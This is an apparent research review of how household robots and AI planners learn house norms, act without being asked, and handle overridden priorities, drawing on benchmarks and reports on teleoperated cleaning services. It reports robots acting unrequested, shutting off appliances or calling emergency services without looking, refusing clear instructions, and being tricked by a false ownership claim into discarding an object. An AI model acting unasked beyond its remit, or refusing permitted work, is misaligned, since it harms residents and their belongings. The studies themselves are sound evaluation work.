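*NormGym* could underestimate how well the models it tests would learn a real household's norms, because most real norms have a purpose that a model can guess, and people can explain them. It could also overestimate this, because its norms never change and every violation draws an immediate penalty that everyone can see. In a home, one person might say nothing at the time and complain to another a week later.

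### Knowing a norm, noticing it and obeying it

These low scores are compatible with the result that models in *LUDIUS* followed a family's written rules even when the researchers reversed them, because those models received the rules in advance. A robot has to know a norm, notice that it applies, and follow it while still doing its job. The difficulty in *NormGym* is mainly finding out what the norm is, while in *NormAct* it is usually noticing that a familiar norm applies. The written rules in *LUDIUS* removed most of the difficulty of finding out the norm and some of the difficulty of noticing that it applied.

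Telling the robot the norm greatly improved performance in both other benchmarks, so writing down the house rules is probably the most useful thing an owner can do. But the planners in *NormAct* still broke the norm in more than a third of trials after receiving the specific rule. People also seldom state norms aloud, as Malle and colleagues point out, and residents may not realize they have a rule, such as keeping laundry off the grandparent's chair, until the robot breaks it. A robot could propose likely rules for each room for the residents to correct. Neither benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably need fewer reminders.

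### Whose norms count

All the characters in *NormGym* share one norm, but people in the same home often don't. For example, one person's family may always serve the oldest person at the table first, while another's serves guests first. *LUDIUS* recognizes that norms can come from a country, a community or a single family. Its week of Korean New Year celebrations supplies one family's rules, so the models don't have to choose between conflicting ones. All the frontier models scored lowest in the week with requests that affected several people, especially when those people wanted different things.

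One approach is to rank norms by how strongly people demand them, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and break the weaker one when two conflict. Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot could judge this strength partly from how people react to violations, for example whether they yell. This is reasonable when a community agrees on which norms matter most, but in a household that disagrees, it could let the resident who complains loudest set the rules for everyone.

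When residents' norms differ, the robot can often avoid choosing between them. If one resident expects it to knock and another doesn't care, knocking satisfies both. It can also let people decide about their own rooms and belongings, so that the remaining disputes are mainly over shared spaces and who owns what. The serving order at dinner is one such dispute. Following either rule breaks the other, so the robot should ask. *RobotValues* (2026) tests household robots on the broader problem of conflicting human values.

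A robot that always accepts the latest claim of ownership is easy to exploit. In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, a Baxter robot refused a second user's order to throw away an object that belonged to the first. The second user then claimed to be the only owner, and the robot threw it away. The system can record two people as joint owners, but it apparently let the claim of sole ownership replace the earlier one. A visiting child could get rid of Casey's mug in the same way. Before doing anything it can't undo, a robot should get the consent of everyone who has claimed the object.

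By asking a clarifying question, a robot can imply that it is willing to do something wrong. Suppose Casey says "Throw away the letter", and there are two unopened letters on the table, both addressed to Blake. If the robot asks which one Casey means, it implies that it would throw away at least one of them. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) cites experiments in which people saw a robot ask this kind of question about a forbidden act. Afterward, they were more likely to think the robot considered the act permissible, and they considered it more permissible themselves.

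Jackson and Williams have the robot simulate every possible meaning before it replies and discard those that are forbidden or impossible. If several remain, it asks only about those. If one remains, it says what it assumes the person meant and starts doing it. If none remain, it explains why it can't do any of them. In an experiment with human participants, this method reduced both problems.

The last rule can still make the robot infer too much. If one letter is Blake's and the other is Casey's bank statement, the robot will conclude that Casey means the statement, because that is the only letter Casey has the right to throw away. But Casey may have meant Blake's letter, thinking it was junk mail. The robot announces its assumption but doesn't wait for an answer, so Casey has to be listening to save the statement.

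## Tests of unrequested action and overridden instructions

An owner who finds the newspaper in the recycling can't tell from that alone why the robot put it there. The robot's movement policy may have a default task that it carries out whether or not anyone has asked for anything. Its planner may have wrongly inferred that the owner had finished with the paper. Or the owner may have said that leaving people's things alone matters more than a clear table, and the planner cleared the table anyway. These faults need different repairs. Inferring the owner's wishes more accurately would help only with the second, because the policy in the first case doesn't use those inferences and the planner in the third had already been given the owner's priority.

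### Policies with a default task

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language-action policies hold still when nobody has given them a task. The study used six checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies) in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm could do ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Every checkpoint started from the same 200 object arrangements, and only the instruction changed. The robot counted as holding still if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task.

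With an empty instruction, all six checkpoints moved in all 200 episodes. Five of them often went on to complete one of the ten tasks:

| Checkpoint | Did the task when asked | Completed some task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, tuned by the researchers | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% |
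| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% |

SmolVLA completed very little, but it wasn't waiting for an instruction. In 198 of the 200 episodes, its gripper went to the stove first.

Each checkpoint favored one or two tasks. π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, while the researchers' version of GR00T put the wine bottle on the rack or turned on the stove. The favored tasks stayed the same when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx". Since the scenes were identical, these defaults must come from the checkpoints and their training. Training pairs every instruction with a demonstrated movement, and some researchers also delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the training data has no examples of waiting.

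The policy hasn't interpreted anything, so this is neither literalism nor over-inference. The instruction still affected which task the robot did, but not whether it started one. When the researchers gave the two GR00T checkpoints the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the checkpoints did that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. Given an impossible instruction, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", they never held still, and they completed one of the ten tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes.

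The usual way of scoring policies hides this behavior. With an empty instruction, the researchers' GR00T did the scene's task only 6.5% of the time, so by that measure it looks almost inactive.

### Trying to make a policy wait

The simplest safeguard is to block all movement until a command arrives, but overheard conversation can count as a command. The policies completed about as many tasks after "do something" or "xxx" as after an empty instruction. Jang and colleagues therefore tried three other remedies.

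The first attempted fix put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This didn't stop any checkpoint, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. SmolVLA's success on real instructions also fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies apparently treated the sentence as part of a task description.

Another remedy was a gate that has the policy plan its first movements twice, once with the real instruction and once with an empty one. The gate holds the arm still if the two plans differ by no more than the policy's plans normally vary by chance. For five checkpoints, it stopped the arm in at least 96% of episodes without a real task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of real instructions. For π0.5, however, it blocked 22.0% of real instructions and let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes. One of the tasks it tended to block was π0.5's default, which makes sense because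 asking a policy for what it would do anyway hardly changes its plan.

The researchers also trained GR00T three times, with different random seeds, to hold still when the instruction was empty, neutral or random letters. The resulting policies completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with empty or meaningless instructions, although two of the three often let the arm drift by more than 5 cm. But when an instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three moved every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. They had learned to recognize text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not to check whether an instruction can be carried out.

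That last failure could matter most at home, because people will rarely send a robot an empty command but will often ask for a mug that is already in the dishwasher. All of these results come from one simulated kitchen and from policies tuned to its ten tasks, and the researchers tested impossible actions only on the two GR00T checkpoints. Policies with broader training may have weaker default behaviors.

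### Planners that invent a need

Unrequested action is a fault when the robot acts on a need the person doesn't have, but it can also be welcome. *Robots That Take Initiative* cites user studies in which people preferred robots that learned their habits by observation over robots that needed constant instruction.

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated house with a robot, cameras and networked devices. A smoke alarm might mean an overheating pan, a fire, a resident cooking dinner or a broken sensor, and the robot could look before acting. The table shows how often six vision-language models switched off the stove or the water main after smoke and leak alarms.

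| Model | Real dangers (of 6) | Harmless or false alarms (of 8) | Median time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 6 | 8 | 0.5 seconds |
| Luna 6 | 6 | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.7 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 6 | 24.8 seconds |
| Sonnet 5 | 6 | 5 | 22.7 seconds |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 1 | 16.9 seconds |

The three fastest models gave 39 of their 40 commands before taking any pictures. They had time to look, since the overheating pan didn't catch fire until 170 seconds after the alarm. The other three always took a picture first, but Sonnet and Qwen still shut something off after most of the harmless or false alarms.

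The benchmark also included requests, deliveries, falls and chores. The models failed 122 of the 240 episodes. In 42 of the failures they did something the task forbade, and in 16 they omitted a necessary intervention. The 42 cases vary in seriousness. Turning off a stove during a smoke alarm is a small nuisance compared with a fire, so a robot that weighed the two might reasonably act first and check afterward. ElMallah and colleagues count it as a failure because the resident is there and the robot can look. It is harder to defend calling emergency services for someone asleep in bed, which Astra did in a separate test where it received labels for objects and postures but no pictures.

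Gemma had the opposite problem. It took no forbidden action in the main tests, but it made only 1 of 20 necessary emergency calls across all its tests in that house. Its restraint also depended on the house. The researchers ran an ordinary cooking task in eight of ten other simulated homes, and Gemma switched off the stove during cooking in seven of those eight.

The models were much less likely to act unasked when no alarm sounded. None of them locked the house after the resident left, and only Astra emptied the dryer when it finished. Making a planner more cautious in general would therefore reduce unwanted actions but probably make it miss more useful ones.

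### When a request makes a wrong guess more likely

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, tested whether a physical robot arm at a table would act on needs the person didn't have. The system compares pictures from before and after a person moves something, and a vision-language model decides whether the robot should make the next move. The researchers told the model to wait if several moves were plausible or if none was possible. In 120 events where one move was clearly right, such as putting a potato on the cutting board after the person set down a peeler, the robot made the move or asked a useful question 95.0% of the time.

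In another 60 events, the robot should only have waited. For example, the person set down a scoop when nothing on the table needed scooping. These are the shares of events in which the robot picked something up anyway:

| What the person had asked for | Wrongly picked something up |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.3% |
| General help, such as "Help the human with what they are about to do" | 40.0% |
| A specific kind of help | 50.0% |

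The specific request in the scoop events was to move a matching item only "if there is such an item". Even so, having a request seems to have made the model more likely to find something to do, much as Jang and colleagues' policies started moving when given any instruction. The difference between no request and a general one narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), so it could be due to chance.

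Part of the 23.3% may come from the system's design. Once the model names the same object three times in a row, the software ends its reasoning early and makes it pick up that object, so it can no longer choose to wait. This shortcut improved results when there was a right move, but it looks risky when there isn't one.

### False preferences

A robot can also act on a preference the person doesn't have or no longer has. The robot in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) learns that its user usually drinks coffee while working at a computer around 6 a.m., and brings the coffee if it is confident enough that the user will drink it. A user who had just given up coffee might still get a cup, much as Liang and colleagues' question-only agent kept acting on old preferences.

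For comparison, *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 64 tasks that came with no instruction. The agent had a log of the user's past behavior and had to act, propose something or stay silent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 20 of the tasks. It intervened when it shouldn't have in 12 of them, wrongly did nothing in 4, and disregarded the user's refusal in 1.

In another 86 tasks, the user gave a vague instruction and the agent had to work out the user's preferences from the log or by asking. The model failed 48 of these tasks. Chen and colleagues attributed 32 of the failures to not asking enough before acting and only one to mistaking the preference. In one of their examples of a mistaken preference, an agent published a post to everyone, although the user normally shared posts only with followers. These counts come from one model using phone apps, so they can't show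 how often a household robot would make the same mistakes.

### Planners that override a stated priority

Sometimes the person has said what matters most and the planner still chooses something else. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 household scenes in which the possible actions serve different values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying, and the robot could dry the floor or comfort her. Each scene has a generated picture, a description of the robot's task and an average of about seven possible actions. Language models wrote the scenes, predicted how the people in them would react to each action, and labeled the value each action served.

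Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use. Without instructions about values, the models tended to choose actions that kept people safe or fitted in with their routines, and tended to neglect privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When this value matched a model's default choice, the model picked a suitable action in 65.3% to 79.7% of cases. When it conflicted with the default, the model did so in only 13.4% to 24.6% of cases.

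Picking at random would also have been wrong about 80% of the time, and a model that ignored the instruction and always repeated its default would have been wrong every time, because the default served a different value. So the models often left their defaults but didn't reliably find the right alternative. Confusion about what the actions meant explains only some of the errors, because even when models could correctly name the value that an action served, they chose correctly in only 15.9% to 29.3% of the conflicting cases.

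After training on 70% of the scenes, one small model improved from 18.0% to 77.8% in conflicting cases on scenes it hadn't seen.

Most of the ten models are small, with two to eight billion parameters, so the leading models may do much better. The family rules that models followed in *LUDIUS* specified what to do, such as whom to serve first, but the instruction "Put privacy first" leaves the model to work out which action the owner would want.

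### Setting the threshold by the cost of a mistake

A robot should sometimes override its owner, for example if an order would injure somebody. Its designers then have to decide how sure it must be before it acts, asks or refuses. These thresholds depend on how well calibrated the model is, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, about 90% of the judgments it makes with 90% confidence are right. Even a small error in confidence can change what the robot does.

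Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the thresholds from the cost of each mistake. The system estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and then uses a table of costs:

| Robot's response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. With these costs, it carries out an instruction only if

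P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(impossible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

Each number on the right is the extra penalty for carrying out that kind of instruction instead of asking about it. Suppose an owner tells the robot to wipe the table with the spray under the sink, and the robot estimates probabilities of 0.90 that the instruction is clear, 0.06 that it is ambiguous, 0.02 that it is impossible and 0.02 that it is unsafe. The right-hand side is 0.70, so the robot goes ahead. If the estimates were 0.88 for clear and 0.04 for unsafe, the right-hand side would be 1.06 and the robot would ask.

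To get the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and separately score its ambiguity, impossibility and risk, then combines the results using a regression fitted to 432 labeled household instructions. The ten votes aren't enough by themselves, because they were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model. A unanimous vote for "clear" still leaves some probability for each of the other conditions. If that probability is above about 3.6%, a robot that relies only on votes will ask about every such instruction; otherwise it will carry them all out. In two of the six model setups, the votes-only version never carried out a clear instruction.

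Derner tested three small models, each with and without a reasoning step, on 441 new household instructions. With CATWAY, which calculates the response from calibrated probabilities, the models' average penalty was 0.28 per instruction. The same models averaged 0.83 when they chose a response directly, and 0.57 when they also saw the table of penalties.

CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household test and two other robot settings. Across the six setups, it refused them 849 times and asked about them three times, and it still didn't carry them out after a scripted user told it to go ahead. But the models rarely carried out unsafe instructions without CATWAY either, doing so once in 852 decisions when they simply chose a response and four times when they saw the cost table. Most of the savings must therefore have come from avoiding milder mistakes. The downside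 for the user was that CATWAY carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the models simply chose.

Derner also tested CATWAY, without refitting it, on a factory cell, an indoor delivery robot's instructions, and smart-home instructions from other researchers. It was significantly better than the models alone in about half of those comparisons and never significantly worse, but two simpler systems fitted to the same household data did about as well on these tests. All the tests used written scenes and instructions rather than physical robots. Derner also defined the set of candidate designs after seeing test results, which may make the chosen design look better than it is.

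An owner could change CATWAY's priorities by editing the table, without retraining. If the robot's only doubt is whether an instruction is ambiguous, it needs to be more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear before acting. Doubling the penalties for asking lowers this threshold to 71%. But the table has a single penalty for carrying out an ambiguous instruction, whether the robot might bring the wrong mug or shred the wrong letter.

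CATWAY also evaluates only instructions, so it can't help when an alarm prompts the robot to act. A cost table for alarms would have to include the cost of doing nothing while a pan overheats. When ElMallah and colleagues showed models only what each action cost, Astra passed 10 of the 20 tasks instead of 12. In one task, it left the laundry in the dryer and sent the resident a message, calling this "the best inexpensive option".

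## Trials on physical robots and in homes

Most tests of unrequested action took place in simulation or on paper, where a wrong guess can't damage anyone's belongings. A physical robot also has to find the right object, reach it and keep hold of it, so a failure may reveal little about whether the robot understood the request. Some physical trials also left little to interpret, because TidyBot had the user's own examples to work from and the gaze trials on humanoids marked the target for the robot. Other trials have used looser requests.

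### Medicine in a drawer

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen that was new to the system. Before being given a task, the robot explored the kitchen and saved pictures, which the model used to build a 3D copy of the room. A person then said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and asked the robot to throw out "the bad carton."

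The person asking for the medicine didn't say where it was, and the robot couldn't see it. The robot used its saved pictures to locate the drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and threw the carton away. In a second task, a person asked it to put all the coffee bags "in the middle" and throw away the cartons of milk and juice that had gone bad. The robot took "the middle" to mean the kitchen island.

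Huh and colleagues filmed demonstrations of both tasks, which show that the whole sequence can work but not how often it does. The films also can't show what the robot would do if a drawer held two people's medicine, where the meaning of "my medicine" would depend on who was speaking. The wrong medicine could hurt somebody, so this request needs many trials, with successes and failures counted, before a robot handles it unsupervised.

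### A desk and a page of rules

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* describes Thea, software that lets a vision-language model use a robot's abilities one at a time. For tidying a desk, the model can load a page of rules, which the owner can edit, about what to remove, what to keep and how to report afterward. The desk cleanup was a single demonstration, so it has no success rate. In another demonstration, a user asked for a bottle of water when there was none, and the robot asked which of the available drinks to bring instead.

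The researchers did count trials of three other tasks. The robot had to put one object from a table into a basket (20 trials), clear all the objects from a table into a basket (20 trials), or carry a named object from one table to another (15 trials). Thea had the highest success rate on all three, but these instructions leave almost nothing to infer.

Much of Thea's advantage comes from checking its work. After the robot handles an object, a separate model compares the camera view with a description of what the scene should look like if the action worked. If the action failed, the robot can try again. The checker judged 93.3% of 90 test moments correctly, and its only errors were reporting success too soon. The researchers calculate that if each step works 80% of the time, five steps in a row succeed with probability 0.33, and that checking, with up to five attempts per step, raises this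 to 0.91.

Checking that the scene matches a description can't catch a misunderstanding. If the robot mistakes a signed form for rubbish and drops it in the bin, the scene matches the description and the check passes. Suppose the robot has a 0.8 chance of understanding the request. Retries would then raise the probability that the owner gets what they wanted from 0.26 to 0.73, but more retries could never raise it above 0.8. The share of failures involving a misunderstanding would also rise, from about 27% to about 73%. As robots get better at handling objects, interpreting requests correctly will therefore matter more.

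### Tidying with a record of the household

*RobotAgentBench* gives robots information about a household, such as its routines, storage places and residents' preferences. Some requests name a task. One, for example, asks the robot to pack a wallet or a sunglasses case without saying where in the room it is. In four broader scenarios (preparing dinner, hosting guests, preparing to leave and tidying the room), the robot must work out the tasks for itself.

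Most of the benchmark runs in simulation, in 50 layouts that the researchers developed from one real home. They also ran a subset of the tasks on a physical AgiBot G1, along with one version of each of the two broad scenarios, tidying and preparing to leave. Each system had 30 runs per task or scenario.

Two tests try to separate understanding from physical skill: the robot only has to touch the objects it chooses, not handle them. In the discovery test, it must touch every object that needs attention and may touch at most two others. In the reasoning test, it must touch the one object that meets a need. For example, if someone wants to keep the rain off their head and shoulders, the robot must touch the umbrella on the sofa, not the cap.

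The table gives scores out of 100 for an agent that used GPT-6 Astra to plan and to write movement code, and for InternVLA-A1.5, a vision-language-action policy working alone. The simulated scores are for the same subset of tasks.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra, simulated | GPT-6 Astra, physical | InternVLA-A1.5, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding what needs attention | 38.4 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Choosing the object that meets a need | 45.8 | 44.2 | 10.0 |
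| Carrying out explicit instructions | 35.8 | 33.0 | 10.7 |
| Broad scenarios | 8.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

Moving to the physical robot made little difference to the choice of object. GPT-6 Astra's score of 44.2 probably understates how well it understood the requests, because a robot that never reached its chosen object scored zero. In the full simulated test, the model's reasoning score was 38.3 when it relied on its own movement code. The score rose to 63.3 after ten rounds of improving its tools, and to 73.3 when it could also use a learned policy. The model's understanding of the requests is unlikely to have improved that much.

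An agent using Gemini 4 Argon scored 80.0 on the same simulated test with no learned policy, but the researchers didn't try it on the physical robot.

The broad scenarios remain far harder. The best system in simulation averaged 15.4, with 17.6 for tidying and 13.9 for preparing to leave. The agents often wrote suitable instructions for themselves, then got stuck repeating one small task. A robot that failed this way would be more likely to leave a room untidy than to put everything in the wrong place.

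### Scoring help that nobody requested

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot could step in at the right moment without being asked. The system, ProAgent, uses one model to keep deciding whether to intervene and another to decide what to say or do. The robot is given its general responsibilities but not the specific event to watch for.

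The physical evaluation used Reachy Mini, a small robot, in 60 cases. The robot had to guide someone through an activity in 20 cases, warn of an error or danger in another 20, and respond to some other need in the remaining 20. Each cell in the table gives the average timing error in seconds, followed by the outcome score from 0 to 1.

| System | Guidance | Warning | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
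| ProAgent | 1.28 s, 0.910 | 1.26 s, 0.893 | 1.98 s, 0.849 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.50 s, 0.821 | 1.62 s, 0.827 | 9.15 s, 0.640 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.56 s, 0.759 | 4.08 s, 0.712 | 11.06 s, 0.676 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.29 s, 0.480 | 21.39 s, 0.326 | 10.09 s, 0.189 |

The timing error is the gap between when the robot intervened and when it should have, so a warning two seconds early counts the same as one two seconds late. The outcome score measures how many of the required events happened with the right content and the right people or objects, and it drops to zero if the events happened in a forbidden order.

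Some of the general-purpose models' timing errors may come from slow responses rather than poor judgment. In a related test on recorded videos, commercial models took about 15 to 20 seconds to produce their first words, while ProAgent took about one second.

Neither score measures whether the person wanted the help. The video test gives some idea of how often ProAgent would interrupt for no reason. When it had only general responsibilities, it made 0.18 responses per minute that matched no correct moment, or about 11 an hour. Most homes are probably less eventful than the test videos, but even a few needless interruptions an hour could annoy people. Yang and colleagues caution that inferring a need is different from having permission to act on it.

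*Robots That Take Initiative* proposes a more demanding measure, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the robot. The robot gets credit for work it saves and for useful things that would otherwise not have been done, and loses credit for work it creates. If it saves the owner five minutes by clearing the table but the owner then spends twenty minutes looking for a form, the net loss is fifteen minutes. In simulations where the person adapted to the robot, some earlier systems added more work than they saved. A physical trial could use the same measure by comparing days with and without the robot.

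### Paid cleaning and remote operators

Commercial robots still cannot do most household tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026), but companies have begun to sell cleaning by humanoids. *Gatsby's Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call* (Barrientos, 2026) describes a $150 visit in San Francisco in May 2026 as the first such visit in the country. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house*, an October Reuters report by Frandino, covers a San Francisco company that is betting humanoids can cope with clutter that earlier machines could not handle.

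Tau Robotics runs one such service in San Francisco. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that Tau's pilot program was open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. Remote technicians wearing VR goggles supervise the AI and take over when the robot gets stuck. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, said the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that this is "directed by mostly humans at the moment." He expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029.

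Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a Tau cofounder has also said the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. The two statements are compatible if the robot can push a vacuum cleaner by itself once a person has chosen which floor to clean. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot copies an operator's movements. Because a person interprets the request in much of this work, a well-judged cleaning is poor evidence that the AI understood it.

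An operator wearing goggles can recognize a signed form, but may be no better than the robot at judging whether the owner still needs it. Asking the owner is awkward because Tau's robots have a speaker but keep their microphones off (The Gadgeteer, 2026). The operator can talk to the customer but can't hear the reply, so the customer would have to nod or point.

Tau says its robots adapt to each household's preferences. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that the news story that reported this claim didn't test it or specify how much the robots do autonomously.

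Other home humanoids have relied on operators in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that 1X's Neo did none of its tasks autonomously when a journalist tried it in 2025. BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* reported that people controlled both Neo and a rival, Eggie, during chores such as putting away dishes.

AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026) describes a service in Beijing and Shenzhen that leaves more decisions to the AI. A robot made by X Square uses its cameras to pick out areas that need cleaning. It works beside a human cleaner, who handles jobs such as the kitchen and windows. Together they cost about $22 for three hours. The human cleaner can presumably step in before the robot throws away something important.

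### What companies would have to record

The mishaps in these accounts are mostly physical. During one visit, Tau's robot knocked things over and left taps dripping, and a robot in the BBC's report spilled water while tending plants. Even the dripping taps are hard to classify, because the robot's claw may have been unable to turn them any further, or the operator and the AI may both have failed to check them.

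A journalist's visit is also a poor way to find out whether robots discard or misplace people's belongings, because the owner may not notice that a form is missing for weeks. Tau had completed only a couple hundred cleanings by November 2026. Even if a company followed up on 200 visits and found no lost belongings, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5% per visit. At that rate, a customer with weekly cleanings would have a slightly more than 50% chance of losing something within a year.

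To measure these mistakes, a company would need to record:

- what the customer asked for, in their own words, and any later correction
- each object that the robot moved or threw away, with a picture and its new location
- whether the customer, the operator or the AI made each choice
- what the customer found missing, misplaced or wrongly left alone, both that day and a few weeks later

The company would have to ask people about the robot's mistakes, since they don't always report them. It would also need the same records for human cleaners, who sometimes throw away the wrong thing too.

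Companies already collect much of the video. Tau keeps its footage indefinitely unless a customer requests deletion, and PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data. But silent footage of a robot putting a newspaper in the recycling can't show whether the customer wanted it there. Permanent video also exposes private items such as bills and receipts, a risk that Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, raised with CBS News. A short list of the robot's decisions, with one picture of each discarded object, would show its judgment more clearly while exposing less of the home.

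While operators still make most choices, a company could have the AI record what it would do with each object before the operator decides. When the AI and the operator disagreed, the company could use the customer's answers to check which was right, without letting the AI throw anything away.
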